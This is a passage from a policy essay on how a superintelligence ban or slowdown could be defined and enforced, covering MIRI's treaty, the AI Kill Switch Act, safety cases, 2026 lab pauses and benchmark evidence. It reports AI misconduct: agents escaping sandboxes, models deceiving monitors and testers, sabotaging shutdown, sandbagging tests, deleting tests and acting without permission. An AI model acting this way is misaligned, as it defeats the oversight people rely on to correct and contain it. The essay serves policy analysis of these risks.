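The agency could propose changes to the training limits, the list of approved training methods and the boundaries of restricted research. The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto a change. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

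These vetoes would prevent either government from raising the training limit on its own to please its technology companies, but they would also let either one block a reduction. If someone discovered a method that made training runs of 10^23 operations dangerous, a country that wanted to exploit it could veto a lower limit, and the emergency limit would expire after a month.

Other countries would have little say. A French hospital that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^22 operations, about two weeks on 16 H100s, would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, though a medical exemption could create a presumption in its favour. France could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and adopt others that France opposed. If France withdrew, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

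### Where restricted research would end

Critics say that a ban on superintelligence amounts either to no ban or to a ban on general AI research. MIRI openly chooses the second, so its ban would clearly prohibit specific activities, such as a company training a general-purpose model with 10^25 operations.

The treaty's rule is less definite for researchers who need few machines, because it depends on how three adverbs are interpreted. Article VIII restricts their work if it would "materially" advance toward superintelligence, and its main examples are methods that "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce computation.

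Suppose that eleven teams each find a way to cut the computation that training requires by 10 per cent. No single cut is dramatic, but together they reduce the computation to less than a third of the original amount (0.9^11 ≈ 0.31), which is a year's progress at the rate that worries MIRI. If the agency reads "dramatically" strictly, it will allow all of them. To prevent their combined effect, it would have to restrict ordinary engineering, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, which would help weather forecasters as well as AI companies.

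Scher and colleagues lean toward the broader reading. In their commentary, they want the restrictions to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. "Might" is as low a bar as "could lead to" in the Sanders–Casar bill. Yet they hope the restrictions can be relatively narrow and do negligible damage outside AI. The restriction on better chip-making makes this doubtful, because manufacturers use some of the same processes for smartphone chips.

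The official who sorted the six projects would still have to sort most of them under Article VIII. The efficient attention method would probably have to stop, as would any new training method in the mathematics project. The drug agent seems to be allowed because the article names drug discovery, as long as its developers use an existing model and don't improve its general planning. The long memory is the hardest to classify. If it stores notes outside the model, it isn't a training method, so it isn't one of the four listed kinds of research, but it could make an existing model much more capable. The commentary extends the ban to better ways of running models, which the article doesn't mention, although its list is not exhaustive.

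In his talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work. The treaty would still handle doubtful cases better than a flat criminal ban. A researcher could ask the agency for a ruling before starting, and the agency could monitor a borderline project instead of ending it. Mistakes about small projects would also matter less than under a narrow ban, because nobody could legally use the results in a large training run.

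### Monitoring researchers

Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish forbidden research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

Monitoring would be more intrusive the more people it covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Tracking a few hundred people seems feasible, but a few people anywhere in the larger groups could develop a new approach that needs little hardware.

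Yudkowsky and Soares expect most people to obey without being watched. They guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. *what could a policy banning agi look like*, a post on LessWrong, offers the plausible explanation that researchers generally want to pursue ideas they can publish and do work their society approves of. If the ban failed to deter 0.1 per cent of the 70,000 people at the conferences, that would leave 70 people. Even a group that small might make an important advance, since the 2017 transformer paper had eight authors. But those eight worked at Google, and an underground group would have no such employer and no legal way to assemble a large data centre.

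The treaty also assumes that existing models can't do much AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true in August 2025, but they say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. METR later estimated that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI in research, which suggests that this point may be close. An inspector who interviews a company's staff won't necessarily learn what 10,000 copies of its model have been working on. Stricter rules on running models could solve this problem, but they would affect the existing services that the treaty is supposed to leave alone.

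### Benefits, universities and state power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI. Specialised systems would be affected least, because the treaty permits research on particular applications and the agency could exempt training runs for these systems from the limits. General models would largely stop improving, and so would any branch of medicine that needed better ones.

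Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, that means 800 million expected deaths, even leaving future generations aside. At the 0.01 per cent that Ball gave in his debate with Tegmark, the figure is at most 800,000. A delay in medical progress could easily cause 800,000 deaths, but only an extraordinarily harmful delay would outweigh 800 million.

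Universities would lose some freedom to teach and publish. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so most labs could keep their machines. But a student trying to fit speech recognition into a cheap hearing aid might find a way to train any language model with a tenth of the compute. The student would have to report the discovery through a secure channel, the authorities would contain it, and the student might have to start a new thesis.

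Secrecy could also make the ban harder to enforce, because published papers help outsiders notice AI progress. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Plan A, a rival scheme in which countries would let each other see all AI research and then discuss what to ban. This would give regulators earlier warning, but it would also show dangerous methods to every country in the scheme. MIRI's draft relies on the agency to review controlled research and on whistleblowers to report the rest.

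In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would make little difference. They add that under the ban, governments couldn't build superintelligence either. This reply works better for the training limits than for the research controls, because few people want to make nerve gas, but many want to make computers do things more efficiently.

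Scher and colleagues are more candid and list authoritarian abuse among the plan's risks. Their treaty would also permit military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. They consider the present course worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys the company, and one to ten people might then control the world's most powerful technology. That comparison will persuade only someone who thinks people could control a superintelligence built soon. Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't, so they base their case on the threat of extinction.

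### Whether safety research would survive

The halt is meant to give people time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yet the treaty doesn't expressly exempt alignment research. Article IV mentions safety evaluations, but these only test what a model can do or how it behaves. Alignment isn't a specific application like drug discovery either, so it falls under the general rule, which allows research unless it would materially advance toward superintelligence.

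Much AI research could continue under a moratorium on frontier research. Interpretability researchers could study existing models, and their work might be easier if the models stopped changing every few months. Anyone could train small models without permission.

Safety work that changes how developers train large models would be harder to continue. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to direct but also far more useful, so the agency could regard a new method of this kind as an advance in general-purpose AI. Nobody could use the method in a run above 10^22 operations until the agency added it to the approved list. Bengio's Scientist AI would have the same problem, since it depends on new training methods and is meant to become safer with more computation.

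*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post whose title abbreviates the book's, raises the possibility that the ban would make a catastrophe more likely. It considers whether safety research would slow by orders of magnitude, and whether an underground lab might then win the race without knowing what progress had been made.

Suppose superintelligence is five years away without a halt. If a halt makes safety research a quarter as fast but lasts 40 years, researchers get the equivalent of ten years' work instead of five. If it makes the research a hundred times slower, they get less than five months' worth. If an underground lab builds superintelligence after ten years, they get only two and a half years' worth, even at a quarter of the speed.

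Alignment research was MIRI's main work for most of its history, but in 2024 MIRI announced that the research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. It therefore has reason to think that little would be lost if a halt slowed safety research. Anyone who thinks that frontier companies are making good progress on safety would expect a greater loss.

Some problems may also appear only in models more capable than the treaty permits. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to arise at advanced levels of capability, where people couldn't recover from a failure. This is a good reason not to build such models carelessly, but without them, researchers couldn't test solutions to those problems during the halt.

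Some AI companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment problems quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that people may be unable to trust or control even the early ones.

Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Researchers would probably have to test the methods on more capable models before they could be confident in them, so they would need Ball's "sanctioned venue" near the end of the halt. The agency could also permit such experiments earlier through its exemptions, but it would then have to decide for each one whether the model was capable enough for researchers to learn something from it and still weak enough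 to contain.

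## Approval and pause powers that need no definition of superintelligence

An agency can judge experiments one at a time without a general halt or a definition of superintelligence. It needs the power to refuse or withdraw permission, and a standard for deciding when to do so. Max Tegmark favours a law of this kind, although he heads the institute that published the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. He told Dean Ball that such a law would be quite easy to write, because it would define the harms society won't accept and leave superintelligence out.

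### Making the developer prove safety

In Shapira's debate, Tegmark modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. If credible experts thought an AI system could cause one of the listed harms, its developer would have to convince independent experts that it wouldn't. The developer might have to show that the system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, or that people can keep it under control. Tegmark would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case, made before launch, that the system won't overthrow the US government.

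Tegmark illustrated this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A law against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would miss a drug that damaged their kidneys, so the FDA asks companies to measure side effects of every kind. Tegmark said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but the FDA had kept it off the market, and most of the 10,000 or so affected children were born in other countries. The actual history supports his argument better, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application over inadequate safety evidence before anyone had linked the drug to birth defects. An official with similar powers over AI could block a system without knowing what would go wrong.

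Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. He said aviation officials ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades meet a certain chemical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear power plant.

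Engineers can reach such a figure by combining the failure rates of components. If a reactor's cooling pump breaks once in 100 years and the backup fails to start one time in 100, the reactor loses both about once in 10,000 years, provided the two failures are independent. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and the safeguards around it may well fail together, because a model that can deceive its monitoring software might have deceived its testers too.

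Ball expected such a regulator to block useful models over job losses. He would rather regulate the points where AI meets the physical world, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen the orders for pathogens. Screening would hinder a terrorist who needs a virus, but not an AI that breaks into computers. Ball did say he would be open, depending on the specifics, to working out guarantees that AI companies should be able to make about tests of their models. The two men are closer to agreement on this than on the 2025 statement.

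### Orders to slow or shut down a model

Tegmark's regulator would act before launch. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a power to act afterwards. The secretary could order a company to take action once a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

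- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these depends on how intelligent the AI is. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending a few accounts to shutting the model down. The company would have to obey even while it appealed, or pay up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no end date for an order and no condition for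 lifting one.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power as covering models that the government "deems too dangerous", but the bill allows an order only after an incident has happened outside structured testing. A credible risk alone would not be enough. The power therefore suits a chatbot that causes a series of small accidents better than a system whose first accident could be too severe to recover from.

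Lieu cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but even that might not qualify. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking part in a structured test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The fourth kind of incident, by contrast, is very broad. If a programmer asks an agent to make some software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, it has pursued a goal that nobody intended. On a literal reading, the secretary could then issue an order, and only the requirement of proportionality would keep it modest.

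The bill would generally apply to AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could revise both definitions annually. A company that kept all its AI in-house would be exempt, however powerful the AI was.

Groups that disagree about a ban have agreed on this bill. Its supporters include ControlAI, which drafted the British ban, and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head wanted something more measured than the Sanders–Casar bill, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

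### Safety cases

A developer that has to convince a regulator needs a way to present its evidence. Other industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to decisions about training and describes four arguments a developer could make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

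Inability is the easiest of these arguments to check. A model that can't write a working program can't hack into a bank. But developers can no longer make this argument once their models become capable enough, and the other arguments rely more on how the model behaves. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers couldn't rule out either that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could deliberately underperform on tests. Reassuring test results are much weaker evidence that such a model is safe.

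In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

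The Chinese journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving training runs. The training team documents the training meant to align the model, the barriers that contain it and how it is monitored. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, examine the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

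Under these rules, a run stops when the argument for its safety fails, and nobody has to decide whether the model is close to superintelligence. The weakness is that the people with the vetoes work for a company that wants to release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doesn't know whether the procedure would be enough, but thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it. A law could give a veto to an outsider. OpenAI says it wants legislation of some kind, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits the company to working with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

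### What the companies stopped in 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own frontier work in 2026, they had to decide which work to halt. OpenAI explained its first halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and announced another in September.

| OpenAI's halt | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet through tools | A check that each workload was safe |
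| Two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | None stated; OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend monitoring |
| On hold on 18 August | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Evidence from smaller runs and evaluations |
| On hold on 18 August | Astra workloads that fell short of new security rules | A move to more secure systems |
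| September | Other training, evaluation and tool use involving the most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the break-in, and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its own framework to pausing development at that threshold, and that it had never before paused development for safety reasons. Mowshowitz quotes Altman giving a broader reason, that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

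A smaller incident triggered the September halt. An agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. But the halt was broader. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

These descriptions identify the work by the model, the training method and the model's access to tools. An engineer at OpenAI could probably tell whether a given run had to stop, although "defined broadly" leaves some doubt. OpenAI said the August pause "did not halt all research", which is good evidence against the claim that a halt must stop either all frontier AI work or none of it. However, OpenAI could name its largest planned run, while a legislature has to describe such a run in terms that fit every company, and a company could try to evade the statute by splitting one large run into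 three.

The conditions for resuming are much less definite, and an outsider can't check whether a company is confident. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold, and OpenAI alone decided that the smaller runs had supplied enough evidence.

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks together with the software in which a model attempts them, so Anthropic could stop the riskier tasks and keep training on the others. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of new frontier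 models by six weeks and said this decision was independent of any security incidents. A developer can set a delay like this by date, without defining a trigger or a safety standard.

Withholding a product is a smaller step than stopping the research behind it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive about what it had done and took actions without permission, but the company hoped to continue training from the same base model.

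OpenAI called its August measures "pacing". A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, use the same term. Both call for the frontier to advance more slowly, which is a broader target than superintelligence. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation.

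Someone who wants to slow frontier AI development doesn't have to define superintelligence, but does have to say how much slowing is enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means companies have "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they slow down voluntarily or are required to, rather than a fixed delay. On that view, deciding how long a pause should last requires first defining what counts as safe.

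### Who must apply, and what counts as proof

A law that required approval for every AI system would cover a hospital's program for finding tumours. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* (Bhatti, 2025), Tegmark would sort AI into four levels of risk. A translation program might be at level 1, and a system that designs proteins or DNA at level 3 or 4, with much stricter requirements. A general model that can do both is harder to assign to a level.

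Another approach is to test models for general ability. Under the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, published on METR's website, a developer keeps testing its most advanced models, and stricter measures take effect once a model crosses set thresholds. The developer also uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, to forecast when its models will cross them. These forecasts give a regulator some warning before the training run. The framework sets the thresholds conservatively because simple benchmarks only roughly indicate dangerous abilities.

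OpenAI has proposed a measure of its own. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with companies proving at each threshold that they have adequate safeguards. To set the thresholds, OpenAI prefers perplexity, in combination with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

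exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. At 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. A regulator could track a model's progress with this single number. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company might stay within a perplexity limit while reinforcement learning made its model far better at hacking. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

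An approval system therefore still needs proxies. But as in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, a mistake does less damage than it would under a criminal ban. Reviewing too many models is acceptable as long as the regulator approves the harmless ones.

Whether a regulator could approve a model depends on what it accepts as proof of safety. If a model does nothing harmful in n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of harm is below about 3/n. To show that the model causes harm less than once in a million uses, the developer would therefore need about three million clean tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI asks researchers in its guidelines to look for this behaviour.

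The regulator also needs to decide how much harm matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Kill Switch Act's figures are ten deaths and $100 million. A safety case that met the first standard could easily fail the second.

An approval requirement becomes a ban on every model it covers if the regulator demands proof that no developer can supply, and it stops no model if the regulator accepts a signed promise. Setting the standard of proof therefore poses the same dilemma that critics raise about a superintelligence ban. But a regulator can adjust the standard for each case as evidence accumulates, whereas a legislature would have to amend the definition in a statute.

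### Whether anyone can show safety before building

Ball in effect objects that the 2025 statement's exit clause is circular. Scientists must agree on safety before the ban can end, but some of the evidence they need comes only from building large parts of what the ban forbids. If he is right, the ban could never end in the way the statement's signatories intend.

Drug approval avoids this circle because a company can test a new drug on a few volunteers before it is allowed to sell it. If the drug is poisonous, only the volunteers suffer. But a single copy of a superintelligence in one laboratory could endanger everyone if it escaped. The makers of nuclear reactors avoid the circle by calculating the risk before they build, but they understand reactors much better than anyone understands neural networks.

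Supporters of approval can reply that the evidence may come from smaller systems. A regulator could permit a model slightly more capable than the last one, in a confined setting, and use the results to decide about the next. OpenAI already does something similar. It waited for evidence from smaller runs before starting its largest. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and release to outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The company now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to find gaps.

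OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few employees used a model trained to work on tasks for a long time, and that it failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Ball could point out that OpenAI learned about these failures only by building and using the model, though his opponents could reply that limited use was enough to reveal them and that OpenAI had time to respond.

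That sequence depends on surviving the first failure. If the model that fails is capable of taking over, people may not get a chance to write better tests. Evidence from weaker models may also be least reliable at this point. OpenAI warns that as machines get smarter, they operate in environments increasingly unlike those in their training, and can fail to apply the values they learned there.

Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if they make each step sufficiently safer. Suppose there are 20 stages between today's models and superintelligence, and each carries a 1 per cent chance that misleading evidence makes it seem safe to continue and an irreversible catastrophe follows. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. If the regulator halves the size of each step, there are 40 stages, and the total falls only if the risk at each stage drops by more than half. That is plausible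 when failures appear gradually and researchers learn from each one, but not when a dangerous ability appears all at once.

Ball is right that nobody can have direct evidence about the first superintelligence before it exists, but that doesn't mean scientists couldn't agree beforehand. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11, but Apollo 10 had flown to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and come back, and engineers were confident enough to attempt a landing. They were extrapolating, as AI researchers would have to, but they had a much better theory and were risking only a few lives.

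The statement would allow such rehearsals, since it prohibits only superintelligence. But unless every stage needs approval, someone would have to recognise the last safe rehearsal, which requires the definition Tegmark hoped to avoid. If scientists never gather enough evidence to agree, the ban stays in force. Ball would count that as a failure, but a signatory who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone could reasonably say the ban was working.

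## Evidence on whether general capability and superintelligence come apart

Whether anyone could recognise the last safe stage before superintelligence depends partly on whether AI's abilities can improve separately. If general models could get better at medicine without also getting better at hacking and AI research, a legislature could allow the first kind of progress and stop the second. If these abilities always improve together, the legislature would need another threshold, such as the point at which AI does most AI research.

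### Whether abilities improve together

Researchers have studied this with a method psychologists developed for research on human intelligence. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and look for a common factor, a single number for each model that accounts for most of the differences in scores. If models that do well in chemistry nearly always do well in law, for example, one number can predict both scores.

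The common factor is strong. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covered 77 open models and found that a few numbers explained most of the variation in their scores. The first measured general ability, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90 per cent, but covers only 19 models and five benchmarks.

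*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single common factor accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in test scores across a set of frontier models, as much variation as 9.53 average tests. In random data, the largest factor would account for less than 1.79 tests' worth 95 per cent of the time, so the result is almost certainly not due to chance.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that summarises each model's capabilities in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, assumes that one number is enough and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, but also says that real models are more varied. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Claude models and nicknamed "Claudiness".

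In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks also correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had mainly built a more capable model.

These results support the critics' view that frontier models tend to improve in all areas at once. But they describe only the models that companies have chosen to build, and companies train each new model on more text, mathematics and code together. Abilities may therefore improve together because companies train for all of them, not because one requires another. A law that rewarded companies for leaving out some of this material might produce models with a different mix of abilities.

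The studies also leave out the systems that would best show that an AI can excel at one task without being good at others. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can't take a law exam, so it doesn't appear in tables of language models' scores. If researchers scored it zero on every test it couldn't attempt, the common factor would look weaker. Some of the factor's strength also comes from the choice of tests, because exams in similar subjects will seem to reveal a general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* draws this conclusion from its own result and proposes testing more basic and distinct abilities.

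Even a strong common factor allows dangerous exceptions. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variation that the factor explains. Every loading in the study of 156 models was above 0.76. At 0.76, the factor explains about 58 per cent of the variation (0.76² ≈ 0.58) and leaves 42 per cent unexplained. If a hacking test had that loading, a model with a mediocre general score could still be very good at hacking. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models.

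A regulator would also need the pattern to hold for models stronger than any in the data. Correlations can fail outside the range in which they were observed. Children's vocabulary and shoe size rise together for years, for example, but vocabulary keeps growing after feet stop. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis, the usual way of finding these factors, only summarises scores and makes no claim that the data could refute. The paper therefore tests competing methods by fitting them to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on a benchmark and predicting the rest, which is closer to what a regulator has to do.

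Recent AI progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI cautions that it had too little early data to be sure of detecting a change.

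A common factor would give lawmakers a simple trigger for review, since a regulator could examine every model above a chosen score on one index. But it also suggests that a general model that becomes much better at diagnosing diseases will probably become better at writing dangerous software. Casar could more easily keep his medical breakthroughs if they came from systems like AlphaFold than from the next version of ChatGPT.

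### Whether anyone can measure AGI

A law that stopped AI at AGI would stop it before superintelligence, provided that someone could tell when AI had reached AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test adapts human psychological tests to measure ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, reading and writing, and memory, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gives scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 58 per cent for GPT-5.

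The total combines very uneven scores. The models did well in mathematics, reading and writing, but scored close to zero on storing long-term memories. Developers partly compensate for this by letting a model read a very large amount of text at once, much as someone who couldn't form memories might reread a diary every morning.

On this scale, the long-memory team in the earlier example would be doing the most important work towards AGI, because the mathematics team could add few points to an already high score. An official who judged the six projects only by how much they improved general performance might have missed this.

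But the score can't be used to identify a superintelligence. It stops at 100 per cent, and a model that solved every open problem in mathematics would still get only ten points for that ability. A model with no marks for long-term memory and full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't remember instructions from the day before.

AI had come more than halfway to AGI by one measure, but other tests made it seem much further away. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI also released in 2025, used real projects from professions such as architecture and game development. The best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5 per cent of them. AI has advanced a good deal since then, but the choice of test would still affect how close to AGI it seems.

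Greg Brockman set off a public dispute in September 2026 when he suggested that OpenAI's Astra could count as AGI. Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how to succeed in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test harness and 99.9 per cent on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

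ARC Prize was right to be cautious, because a model can master unfamiliar puzzles and still be bad at running a hospital. But even if everyone had accepted the test as decisive, a law with a threshold of 90 per cent would have covered Astra with one harness and not with the other. A company that wants publicity will choose the harness that gives the highest score, but it would choose the standard one if a high score made the model illegal. A regulator would have to look for the best harness that anyone could reasonably build, and somebody might build a better one soon afterwards.

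### AI research as the dividing line

The US bill's precursor clause on automated research depends instead on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

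In the main published measurement, METR plotted models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index by date and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

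METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On that estimate, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 without help from AI.

The factor of 1.9 depends on how METR handled the data. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look too large. But some rates of growth had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practice.

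Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He has a point, and a government enforcing a moratorium would face the same problem. Its inspectors would need to see the evidence, and it might have to enforce the law without telling the public why.

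### How much faster is "greatly"?

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose compute used to supply 40 per cent of progress and algorithms 60 per cent. For progress to double while compute grows at the old rate, algorithms must supply 160 per cent of the old total, which means improving 1.6/0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast.

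Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

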